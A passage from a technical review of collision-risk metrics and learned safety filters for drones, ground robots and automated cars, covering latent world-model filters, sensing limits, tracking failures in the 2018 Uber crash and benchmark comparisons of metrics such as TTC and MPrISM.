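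*Omni-IGN* (2026) reduces the depth image to 16 numbers by dividing the central 90 degrees of the view into 16 sectors and keeping the shortest distance in each, capped at 3 metres. A network estimates the collision probability from these numbers and the proposed action. If the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, the software adjusts the action until the estimate is low enough or it reaches a limit on attempts. Using so few inputs keeps the calculation simple, but the cap leaves too little room for fast flight, because a drone that brakes at 4 m/s² needs more than 3 metres to stop from any speed above 4.9 m/s.

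The collision predictor in *DevGRU* (2026) uses the depth image alone. Such a predictor can detect that a wall is close, but it gives the same number for flying into the wall and for turning away, so a planner cannot use it to choose between the two.

*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested whether an agent's own scores for its possible actions indicate danger, using simulated agents that follow directions through buildings. It measured the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen dangerous decision above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For decisions at places where the agent had not yet been stuck, signals from the agents' own outputs scored 0.48 to 0.65, and depth measurements scored 0.71 to 0.85. An agent can therefore be confident in an action that runs it into a table. However, depth measurements missed limits of the walkable area that have no visible surface.

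### Learning the gap between distance and safety value

Derajić trains networks on exact safety values instead of recorded crashes, so the labels already account for everything the robot could still do. In the version for stationary obstacles, the robot has a map of the 6 by 6 metre area around it. Derajić collected 2,000 such maps for a four-rotor drone in a simulated forest, then mirrored and rotated them to obtain 16,000. A grid solver took 16.3 hours to compute the safety values for all the maps, or about 3.7 seconds per map. In the flight tests, a new map arrived every 0.2 seconds, too fast for the solver to keep up.

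The trained system uses two networks. A large one processes each new map once and generates the roughly 3,600 parameters of a small one, which then calculates the correction for the robot's current position and motion 200 times a second. Because the filter only needs values near the robot's position, Derajić trained the networks on just the central patch of each map. For a ground robot, this cut the stored data by a factor of about 39.

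The estimated safety value is the measured signed distance minus the correction:

*V̂(x) = l(x) − r(x)*, with *r(x) ≥ 0*

The network's last step applies *log(1 + eᶻ)*, which is positive for every input *z*, so even an untrained network can only lower the measured distance. That distance is already negative inside a mapped obstacle, so the safety value is negative there too. A network that estimated the safety value directly could give a positive value there.

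Outside the obstacles, the estimate can be too high or too low. The table applies invented network errors to the car from the earlier examples, which drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and needs 6.25 metres to stop.

| Position | Signed distance | Exact value | Network's correction | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m inside the wall | −0.2 m | −6.45 m | 0.1 m | −0.3 m |
| 5 m before the wall | 5 m | −1.25 m | 4 m | 1 m |
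| 12 m before the wall | 12 m | 5.75 m | 13 m | −1 m |

At 5 metres the correction is too small, so a car that can no longer avoid a collision is classified as safe. The correction is too large at 12 metres and would trigger a needless intervention. The error is harmless only inside the wall. Even where the estimate has the right sign, its slope can be wrong, and a filter that uses the slope to choose an evasive action may choose a bad one.

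The guarantee also covers only obstacles on the map, and a new map can lower the value abruptly. Derajić examined this risk for a ground robot that drives at a constant 1 m/s and cannot stop. Its map extends 3 metres in each direction and updates 20 times a second, so a new obstacle at the edge is at least 2.95 metres away when it appears. The robot's tightest turn has a radius of 2 metres, which leaves about a metre to spare in front of a flat wall, but an inner corner between two shelves can require more than that extra metre.

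### Simulation and hardware results

To test the learned filter on the simulated quadrotor, Derajić paired it with a controller that flies towards the goal and ignores obstacles, so every evasive movement came from the filter. He ran 200 scenarios with ten cylinders each. A further 200 scenarios used radii from 0.2 to 1 metre, whereas all the cylinders in training had a radius of half a metre. He compared the learned filter with a hand-designed one that used the measured distance and two fixed settings, which he had tuned in the training environment. A run succeeded if the quadrotor reached the goal in time without a collision.

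| Filter | Familiar obstacle size | Unseen sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance minus learned correction | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Safety value learned directly | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Hand-designed | 58.5% | 45.0% |

The hand-designed filter lost 13.5 points on the unseen obstacle sizes, while the learned filters lost at most two. Derajić suggests that the fixed settings would need retuning for each size, whereas the learned filters generate a new safety function from each map. The experiment does not separate the method's effect from that of its tuning, so a more carefully tuned hand-designed filter might have done better than 45%.

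The filter in the middle row lacks the guarantee about mapped obstacles, but it did almost as well as the filter that has it, with two fewer successes in 200 runs on familiar sizes and four fewer on unseen ones. Most of the improvement over the hand-designed filter seems to come from training on exact safety values. The guarantee rules out one kind of error, which was evidently rare in these tests.

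Derajić tested three planners without a filter on a real delivery robot in ten arrangements of obstacles. The planners succeeded in two, four and seven of them. With either learned filter added, the weakest planner succeeded in all ten, which is strong evidence that the filter helped it. Its lead over the best unfiltered planner is less certain. If the two were equally good, all three failures would fall to the unfiltered planner by chance about one time in ten.

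In these trials, the estimated value occasionally dropped slightly below zero without a collision, because the map enlarges obstacles by a physical safety margin. Derajić also demonstrated the filter, without a comparison, on a palm-sized quadrotor that had only four range sensors and built its map by spinning in flight.

Another of his systems subtracts a learned correction from the predicted distance to moving obstacles and uses the result to limit where a planned path may end. In ten trials with pedestrians who crossed in front of the robot faster than it could drive, the system avoided every collision, while the best of the other planners succeeded in seven. The system's guarantee applies only to the pedestrians' predicted positions.

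### Safety values inside a learned world model

Some failures cannot be measured by distance. For example, a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets by the closed end spills the sweets without hitting anything. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) compute safety values for such cases from camera images and call the result a latent safety filter.

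The filter relies on a world model, a pair of networks trained on recordings of what the robot saw and did. An encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers called the latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state for a given action. A further network, the failure classifier, learns from labelled images to give safe latent states a positive score and failures a negative one. The safety value then follows the same recursion as before:

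*V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }*

The classifier's score *ℓ(z)* replaces the signed distance, and *z′* is the latent state that the model predicts after action *a*. The score has no unit, so a value of 0.3 does not mean 30 centimetres.

In one test the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many to compute *V* on a grid, so the software learns *V* by trial and error within the model's predictions. It encodes a recorded image, tries actions for up to 25 predicted steps, and starts again from another image before the predictions drift too far from the data. The original recordings must contain failures, but the robot does not have to fail again during this stage.

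Designers can introduce the failure labels at different points. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), some train a classifier on top of a finished world model, others use the labels to help train the world model, and others train a separate encoder on the labels alone. The choice matters because the filter can distinguish situations only by the information the encoder keeps. *AnySafe* (2025) lets users give a running robot an image of what it should avoid.

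Nakamura and colleagues tested their image-based filter on a problem with a known exact solution. A simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle using an image of the whole scene and its own heading. The filter identified 98.6% of the unsafe states, and 91% of the states it rated unsafe were in fact unsafe. The corresponding figures for a network trained with the full state and the true equations of motion were 95% and 96%, so the image-based filter missed fewer unsafe states but raised more false alarms. Starting from 250 states in which a collision was avoidable, the filter steered the car clear of the obstacle in 240 cases, and the network with the full state did so in 246.

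The filter reduced the number of spills from the bag of sweets by 63.6% for a robot trained on demonstrations with sealed bags. About a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still ended in a spill, though usually a small one.

Nakamura and colleagues note that even an exact solution of the recursion would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier, and that the learned solution is itself an approximation. To show the effect of missing data, they trained a world model on recordings in which the car never turned right. The filter then rated states as unsafe when a right turn was the only way to keep the car safe. That error is cautious, but gaps in the data can also be dangerous. For example, a model trained only on dry floors would predict that braking works equally well on wet ones.

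Derajić's guarantee about mapped obstacles has no equivalent here. In the exact recursion, *V* cannot exceed the classifier's score, just as the safety value cannot exceed the distance. But the score is learned, and if the classifier mistakes a collision for a safe scene, the recursion does not correct the error.

The values can also be least reliable for the actions that a filter has to judge. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) explain in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that the usual training uses only actions chosen by the safety policy, the part of the system that tries to avoid failure. In operation, a controller pursuing a task proposes the actions, and the learned values for those actions are often inaccurate. A filter that switches fully to the safety policy in an emergency can tolerate this better than one that makes small corrections to each action, because small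 corrections depend on accurate values for actions close to the proposed one.

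## When different dangers produce the same sensor readings

Better training can reduce a learned metric's errors, but no software can remove the errors that occur when a dangerous situation and a safe one produce the same sensor readings. For example, a car may approach a parked van when a child behind it is about to run into the road, or when nobody is there. If the sensor readings are the same in both cases, any metric computed from them has the same value. The car then either brakes in both cases, which is a false alarm when nobody is there, or drives on in both and fails to brake for the child.

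A simple formula and a neural network with billions of parameters both give the same output for the same input, so neither can distinguish two situations that produce the same sensor readings. Deciding at random would only spread the errors over both. Confusing the two does no harm, however, if the same action is right in both. At walking pace, the car could still stop after the child appeared, so it would not need to know beforehand whether she was there.

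### The safe actions a filter has to refuse

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* shows how to count these errors in recorded data. Each record contains the latent state (the encoder's compressed version of the observation), the robot's action and a label. The label marks the action as a hazard if the backup policy could no longer prevent a failure after it.

Two records almost never have exactly the same latent state, so the method groups records with similar latent states and similar actions. It covers filters that make one decision per group. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose group also contains at least one hazard.

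The paper proves that a filter of this kind must refuse at least this share of safe actions if it accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter has to refuse every group that contains a hazard, including the safe actions in that group. A filter that refuses only these groups accepts no recorded hazard, so the overlap is the smallest achievable share.

In this invented example, three groups contain 100 safe actions and 10 hazards.

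| Group | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

Groups B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 10)/100, or 40%. A filter that refuses both groups has a recall of 100%, but only 10 of the 50 actions it refuses are hazards, a precision of 20%. If it accepts group B, it refuses only 10% of the safe actions and its precision rises to 44%, but it also accepts two of the ten hazards.

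The overlap is sensitive to rare events. One more hazard in group A would raise it from 40% to 100%. It also depends on group size. For one encoder in the paper, dividing the latent states into 200 clusters instead of 50 lowered the overlap from about 53% to 37%. If every record had its own group, the overlap would be zero, but we would learn nothing about new actions. The overlap is therefore most useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of groups.

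### A block that the encoder leaves out

The paper makes such a comparison in a simulated maze, where planning software pushes a ball towards a goal. A block placed at random in the maze appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes the ball if it rejects them. The data come from 3,000 runs with random pushes, in which about 17% of the actions were hazards.

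The experimenters used conformal calibration, a statistical method for choosing thresholds, to set all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Pairs judged correctly |
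|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 86% |

The encoder trained without safety labels produced almost identical latent states for the two scenes in each pair. Its filter rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it made one error per pair. Its overall miss rate was still only 2%, because most hazards involved the walls, which never moved. A filter can therefore meet its target on average and still miss many dangers of one kind.

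This filter refused a far smaller share of safe actions than its 96% overlap. The overlap is the minimum share refused only for filters that make one decision per group and accept no recorded hazard. The calibrated filters could distinguish actions within a group, and they accepted a few hazards.

The planning software then steered the ball in 150 runs, 109 of which had a reachable goal. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of these goals, but 37% of all runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The filter with the separate encoder still let the ball reach 72% of the goals, and it cut wall contacts to 6% and block contacts to 1%. The filters on the two world models also prevented nearly all contacts, but they stopped the ball so often that it reached only 39% and 32% of the goals.

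The camera images showed the block in every case, so a better encoder solved most of the problem, but no encoder can recover what the images do not contain. The experiment also covers only one maze, with one training run for each of the two world models.

### What earlier readings add

A single range reading of 18 metres does not show how fast an obstacle is approaching. If the reading was 20 metres a tenth of a second earlier, the closing speed is 2 metres divided by 0.1 seconds, or 20 m/s. Two situations with the same current reading can therefore have different earlier readings.

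Measurement errors limit what can be inferred from this history. If each range may be off by up to half a metre, the true change is between 1 and 3 metres, and the closing speed is between 10 and 30 m/s. For a car that brakes at 8 m/s² in front of a stationary obstacle, the braking margin could be anywhere from −39 to 12 metres. The same two readings therefore fit both a car that can stop easily and one that will crash unless it can steer clear.

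Taking the readings half a second apart narrows the estimate of closing speed to within 2 m/s, but at 20 m/s the car gets ten metres closer in that time. An error that is the same in both readings cancels out, so a sensor that always reads half a metre too long still gives the right speed. Radar can avoid the calculation because it measures closing speed from the change in frequency of the reflected signal.

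Acceleration is even harder to calculate. Three ranges taken a tenth of a second apart, each with an error of up to half a metre, give a result that may be wrong by 200 m/s². The modified TTC needs the acceleration of the car ahead, so it would be useless with such a sensor.

History does not help if a hidden quantity never affects the readings. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which a visible quantity, *x₁*, stays at zero while a hidden one, *x₂*, grows at a rate proportional to its size. The system is safe as long as *h = 1 − x₁ − x₂* is not negative. If *x₂* starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the system stays safe. If it starts at 0.01 and grows at a rate of 1 per second, *h* falls below zero after 4.6 seconds. Both cases produce identical readings, so no monitor can distinguish them, however long it runs. Checking the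 world model's predictions doesn't help either, because the model predicts the visible quantity perfectly.

If the hidden quantity can reduce safety only by a limited amount, a margin can cover it. Mootz and colleagues call the required margin the fiber defect. It is the largest drop in safety from a chosen reference state to any state that the encoder cannot distinguish from it. For example, suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s, 60 metres from an obstacle, and cannot tell whether the road is dry or wet. If it can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, its braking margin is 35 metres when the road is dry and 10 metres when it is wet. A metric based on the dry road must subtract 25 metres to be safe, so the car starts braking 25 metres earlier than necessary when the road is dry.

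The car could also learn about the grip by braking lightly and measuring how much the wheels slip. But if a hidden quantity affects the readings only weakly, calculating it from them magnifies any errors they contain. In Mootz and colleagues' example, halving the effect doubles the error in the calculated quantity.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, calculate how well any software could perform with a given noisy sensor, even if it used all earlier readings. For a single decision, let *q* be the chance of success with the best action chosen without a sensor, and let *I* be the average information, in bits, that a reading provides about the state. The best possible chance of success, *p*, then has to satisfy:

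*p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I*

If the best blind choice succeeds half the time and a reading provides a tenth of a bit, *p* cannot exceed about 68%.

In one test, a robot chose one of ten paths past six randomly placed cylinders. With a sensor that measured distance in only five directions, the calculated upper limit on collision-free runs was 79%, with 95% confidence. A neural network with a 50-direction sensor avoided collisions in about 86% of runs, which no software using the five-direction sensor could match. Such limits describe average success over many random scenes, and they are valid only if the model of the sensor's errors is accurate.

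### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which missing information causes failures. In an estimation gap, the current observation does not reveal something that matters for safety, such as ice on the road. In a prediction gap, the agent can see a failure once it happens but cannot foresee it from its observations. For example, a camera can show a pedestrian at the kerb without revealing whether she will step out.

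Their experiments involved a robot arm handling objects, not collision avoidance. In the test of an estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 °C. With colour images alone, the filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, because its learned fallback left the pan on the hotplate. When the filter also had an infrared camera, it lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials.

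Accuracy was a misleading measure of how much information the colour images contained about overheating. A simple classifier using these images identified overheating with 87% accuracy, but only 63% when safe and unsafe cases were weighted equally. Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for infrared images.

One remedy is to use the extra sensor only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour images, and then ran the filter with the colour camera alone. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but usually earlier than the filter with the infrared camera, and at more varied temperatures. It had learned from training that lifting the pan helps, but the colour images still did not show when this was necessary.

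In a test of a prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera showed a spill only after it had begun. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-based model predicted a failure probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor in the gripper, it did so only once.

Kim and colleagues then lowered the alarm thresholds so that the filters would miss only about 12% of spills. The camera-based filter allowed the arm to pour in 14% of trials with a full bottle and 18% with an empty one. The rates are similar because full and empty bottles look the same. The filter with the touch sensor also allowed 14% with a full bottle, but 60% with an empty one. The two filters prevented spills equally well, but the one without the touch sensor also blocked most harmless pours.

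A world model can also confuse situations because its training data lacked one of them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted latent state looked like an ordinary safe one, so checking it could not reveal the mistake.

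Like Kahn and colleagues, Seo and colleagues use disagreement between several networks as a warning. Their networks predict the next latent state, and if the predictions disagree by more than a threshold, the filter treats the action as a failure. As a result, the robot also avoids actions that are unfamiliar but harmless.

### Unseen space and limited range

A robot can protect itself against hidden obstacles by treating all unseen space as an obstacle. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) computes safety values this way. Its filter lets the planner act freely until the robot reaches the edge of the region from which it can still stay within observed space.

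If nothing in the surroundings moves, the known free space can only grow, so an outdated safety value is at worst too cautious. The robot can keep using it while the software calculates a new one. Updating the values only where the map has changed cut the average computing time from 21–52 seconds to about one second.

How often the filter intervenes depends on how much the sensor leaves unseen. In simulation, it intervened more often with a camera that covered 60 degrees than with a laser scanner that covered all directions, although the camera had a range of 20 metres and the scanner only three. In a simulated building, a planner based on camera images drove a robot into a door without the filter. With the filter, the robot first turned on the spot until its camera had covered more of the surroundings, then drove through the doorway.

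Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the sensors work perfectly within their range and that obstacles do not move. The child behind the van violates the second assumption. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds can stop for a child who steps out five metres ahead only if it is driving at about 29 km/h or less. Applying this limit at every parked van would slow all traffic on the street, although hardly any vans hide a child.

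A drone that explores a building has to approach unseen space to map it. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (Paudel, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps the drone's centre at least 35 centimetres from both obstacles and unmapped areas. The filter lets the drone approach an unmapped area faster if much of the space around it is still unknown. It also limits the drone's speed to 0.2 m/s, so the drone can fly at most 24 metres in two minutes.

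In a two-minute simulation, the drone explored 82 square metres with the filter and 56 without it. Its smallest distance to an obstacle was 30 centimetres with the filter and 41 without it. A real drone hit nothing in three flights, but in one of them its distance to an obstacle fell to 25 centimetres. The drone's radius is 22 centimetres, so the clearance was only 3 centimetres. According to the recorded values, it also came closer to unmapped space than its limit allowed in all three flights. The 35-centimetre limits were therefore useful as a reserve, but the filter did not enforce them strictly.

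Limited sensor range has a similar effect, because a car must be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover. UN Regulation No 157 requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for a car with a top speed of 60 km/h. Braking at 5 m/s² from this speed takes 28 metres, which leaves 18 metres, or 1.1 seconds, to react. If fog halved the range to 23 metres, a car with the same reaction time and braking would have to slow to about 38 km/h.

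Newer versions of the regulation allow up to 130 km/h, according to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. At that speed, the same reaction time and braking would require a range of about 170 metres. An oncoming vehicle would require a longer range because it also closes the distance.

### Lost tracks

Tracking software links detections of the same object over time, and without this link an agent loses the history it uses to estimate the object's speed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) investigates a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an automated Uber test car struck a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software changed its classification of her several times, as Fortune (2019) reports.

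Each change reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article about the crash. The software therefore failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Even when she was partly in the car's lane, the software planned to swerve around her as if she were stationary. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that, 1.2 seconds before impact, the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, but it was too late to brake safely.

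Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the sensors had provided enough information and the software had failed to use it. Tracking was one problem, and another was that the developers had disabled the car's emergency braking and steering after those systems had behaved erratically.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated how losing track of the vehicle ahead affects braking. On a motorway, when tracking lost that vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds, the software treated it as a new object when it reappeared. The car started braking 0.6 seconds later on average and crashed in 27.3% of runs, compared with none under normal tracking. In stop-and-go traffic, crashes were less common, but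 the gap fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal tracking.

The remedy was to slow down whenever the tracking became unstable. This reduced crashes on the motorway to 9.4% of runs and increased the average travel time by 6.8%. Storing the vehicle's last position and speed would also help, but the car would then sometimes brake for a vehicle that had really left the lane.

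The opposite problem occurs when the software briefly detects an object that does not exist. Ganiuly and colleagues required an object to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could brake hard, which removed 63.7% of the false emergency stops. But the rule delays hard braking for real objects by two frames. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers another six metres in that time.

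### Errors in the agent's own position

A robot with a perfect map can still collide if it is wrong about where it is. If it underestimates the distance it has travelled by 18%, then after five metres it calculates that it is 4.1 metres from the start. An obstacle that seems to be a metre ahead is then only ten centimetres away.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several remedies. Point-based filters use the estimated position and add a safety margin, which can be too small for large errors. Set-based filters look for an action that is safe for every position the robot might be in. This is more cautious, but if an obstacle could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of the robot's path, steering to either side could be wrong, so the robot slows down or stops.

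The new method combines the two approaches by assuming the worst possible state when calculating how fast the safety margin would shrink without control, but using the estimated state to calculate how steering or acceleration would change that rate. Another version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which makes the method faster and less cautious but removes the formal guarantee. The table shows the results of 1,000 simulated drone flights past an obstacle with each filter, at the higher of two reported error levels.

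| Filter | Collisions | Out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ignores errors | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Point-based with adaptive margin | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Combined | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Combined, with neural network | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The neural-network version added little delay to the flights. They took 4.56 seconds on average, compared with 4.50 for the standard filter.

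Rober and colleagues also tested this version on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They shifted its estimated position sideways by another 15 centimetres. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the new filter and in seven of ten with the standard one. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. The experimenters also gave the new filter an advantage, an error limit that covered both the sideways shift and the growing error in distance. A robot in an unfamiliar building might not have such a limit.

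## How the metrics perform when the outcome is known

Researchers can replay a recorded drive and compare each metric's alarms with what happened, but they have to decide when an alarm should have sounded and which drives count as harmless. Those two decisions account for much of the difference between published results.

### Tracing a crash back to the last escape

Yan and colleagues set the deadline for an alarm at the moment the collision becomes unavoidable. To find it, they step through the recording a tenth of a second at a time. At each step, an optimisation program searches for a combination of braking and steering that would keep the car clear of every other vehicle for the next two seconds, assuming the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The deadline is the first step at which no such manoeuvre exists.

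Some simplifications shift this deadline. The program does not require the car to stay on the road, so it counts a swerve onto the verge as an escape, which can make the deadline too late. The deadline can also be too early, because the circles that represent the cars have a radius of 1.3 metres and stick out 30 centimetres on each side of a car two metres wide. Two cars that pass half a metre apart therefore count as colliding.

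Yan and colleagues tested TTC, the PEGASUS metric and MPrISM in this way. The PEGASUS metric assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and heading, while MPrISM assumes that one of them tries to cause a collision. The recordings came from a traffic simulator and consist of 5,050 runs of 400 metres each on a straight three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash. The other drivers' behaviour was based on recordings of real traffic. To get enough crashes without simulating enormous distances, they produced the crash runs in a version of the simulator that makes other vehicles perform dangerous manoeuvres more often. The mix of rear-end, angled and sideswipe crashes matched US statistics.

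### Four misjudged situations

Yan and colleagues examined four encounters in detail. In these, TTC and MPrISM gave an alarm when their value fell below one second, and the PEGASUS metric gave one when the planned escape needed an acceleration of 8 m/s² or more.

| Situation | Outcome | TTC | PEGASUS metric | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car overtakes another in the next lane | No crash | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
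| Another car cuts in | Crash | Miss | Miss | Alarm at the deadline |
| Both cars move into the same lane | Crash | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Another car moves into the adjacent lane | No crash | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

When the car overtook, MPrISM predicted that the other vehicle would swerve towards it and collide with it in 0.6 seconds. The other vehicle stayed in its lane. MPrISM predicted a collision even though the two bodies would not have touched in the swerve, because it counts a collision whenever the centres of two vehicles are closer than a threshold. Yan and colleagues set this threshold to four metres, the width of a lane in their simulation. Two cars side by side in the middle of neighbouring lanes are therefore at the limit, even with two metres of free space between them.

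In the cut-in, the PEGASUS metric assumed the car could escape into the next lane, but the other car moved across more sharply than predicted and closed that route. TTC missed the danger because it covers only vehicles in the car's own lane. In this test, another vehicle counted as in that lane if its centre was within two metres of the car's centre line, so half of its body had to be across the lane marking first. MPrISM gave an alarm only once the collision had become unavoidable, but Yan and colleagues still count this as a success.

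All three metrics failed when both cars changed into the same lane. TTC and the PEGASUS metric failed for the same reasons as in the cut-in, and TTC also failed because the car in front was faster. MPrISM correctly predicted that the vehicles would come together, and their outlines overlapped in its forecast. But it did not register a collision because their centres were more than four metres apart.

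No single distance limit works both for cars nose to tail and for cars side by side, which touch only when their centres are two metres apart. A smaller limit would have prevented the false alarm during overtaking but made the crash in the shared lane even harder to detect. Representing each car by three circles largely solves this problem.

In the fourth situation, another car moved into the lane next to the car's own and stayed there, but MPrISM assumed that the other car would keep steering into the car's lane. A better outline would not have helped, because a metric that must allow for the worst case cannot distinguish a lane change that is about to end from one that will continue.

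### More alarms, more crashes caught

Four examples cannot show how often each error occurs, so Yan and colleagues also ran the metrics on all the recordings with many thresholds. MPrISM had the highest recall but generally lower precision than the other two. The PEGASUS metric detected more dangerous moments than TTC at about the same precision. Both miss crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, and TTC also misses many sideways collisions.

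Raising MPrISM's distance limit from two metres to three or four produced the same trade-off, with higher recall but lower precision, and so did raising its alarm threshold. A threshold of 0.8 seconds gave the best balance between recall and precision in these data.

Yan and colleagues then required the alarm to come half a second or a full second before the deadline. Recall generally fell for all three metrics because they had to predict further ahead, but MPrISM's precision rose. Some of its alarms before the crashes had apparently counted as false in the first test only because they came while the collision could still be avoided, which is when a driver or safety filter needs them.

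The ranking of the metrics is plausible because it follows from their assumptions, but the exact figures would not apply to real roads. The simulated car crashed about once every 40 kilometres. A metric with 80% precision in such data would have a precision of about 4% if crashes were a hundred times rarer and harmless traffic triggered just as many alarms. Rarer crashes would not change recall, but the crash runs may favour MPrISM because the simulator made other vehicles behave dangerously, as MPrISM assumes they will.

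Fifty crashes are also too few to measure recall precisely. A metric that flagged 45 of them would have a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.

Simulation can also leave out whole classes of crashes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, point out that simulators almost always vary conditions such as grip, braking delay and visibility independently. If each is bad in 1% of runs, all three are bad together in one run in a million. On real roads, heavy rain reduces both grip and visibility, so the combination is much more common. A metric can therefore do well over millions of simulated kilometres while hardly being tested in such conditions.

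Yan and colleagues added one real crash, which a roadside camera system recorded at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A car entered without giving way and collided with one already in the roundabout. MPrISM gave an alarm 0.7 seconds before the collision became unavoidable, and the PEGASUS metric gave one 0.5 seconds before. TTC gave none because it did not treat the entering car as a vehicle ahead. The method therefore works on real recordings, but one crash is little evidence of how often each metric would succeed.

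### Records of human driving

Studies that fit ordinary people's cars with recording equipment provide larger collections of real crashes and near-crashes. The 100-Car study followed 100 vehicles in the United States for a year and about two million miles. SHRP2 is a later, much larger study of the same kind.

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* uses both to compare three kinds of metric. The first kind, which calculates danger from motion, consists of two-dimensional TTC, time advantage (the time by which two road users miss each other at the point where their paths cross) and the emergency index, which measures how hard a driver would have to brake or swerve.

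The Generalized Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) is based on statistics instead. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a way to learn from ordinary driving without crash labels. A neural network estimates the gaps drivers normally keep in a given situation, and the metric is the share of those gaps larger than the current one. For example, if the typical gap is 20 metres and drivers vary by a factor of about 1.6 either way, a gap of 10 metres scores about 0.92 because roughly 92% of drivers would leave more room.

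GSSM adapts to the situation without anyone having to set braking limits or reaction times. But it scores how unusual the driving is, which doesn't always match how dangerous it is. If most drivers on a motorway follow too closely, GSSM gives an ordinary score to a gap that is too short to stop in.

The third metric is the paper's own, a neural network that learns to rank situations by danger. Nobody can say what the exact risk was two seconds before a crash, but it is often clear which of two moments was more dangerous, so the network trains on pairs of moments. Some pairs come from the same conflict, and the later moment counts as more dangerous. Others match a moment from a conflict with one from calm driving. The rest match a real moment with an altered copy, for instance one with a shorter gap.

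The network gives each moment a score *R*, and the training treats the chance that moment *i* is more dangerous than moment *j* as:

*P(i more dangerous than j) = 1/(1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))*

If the scores differ by 2, this chance is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the known orderings as likely as possible. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so training also fixes the scores just before impact at a high value. That way, a threshold means the same thing in every recording.

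### Scores and lead times

The 100-Car data contained 180 dangerous sequences and 129 harmless ones. The score in the table is the share of harmless sequences that trigger no alarm, averaged over thresholds that catch 90% to 100% of the dangerous ones. Guessing would score about 5%. The table also gives each metric's longest average lead time at a precision of at least 90%.

| Metric | 100-Car score | 100-Car lead time | SHRP2 score | SHRP2 lead time |
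|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 80.1% | 3.3 s | 52.0% | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage | 84.0% | 2.9 s | 44.2% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency index | 83.9% | 3.5 s | 45.0% | 2.1 s |
| GSSM | 82.8% | 3.5 s | 76.5% | 2.6 s |
| Learned ranking | 97.1% | 4.3 s | 85.9% | 6.0 s |

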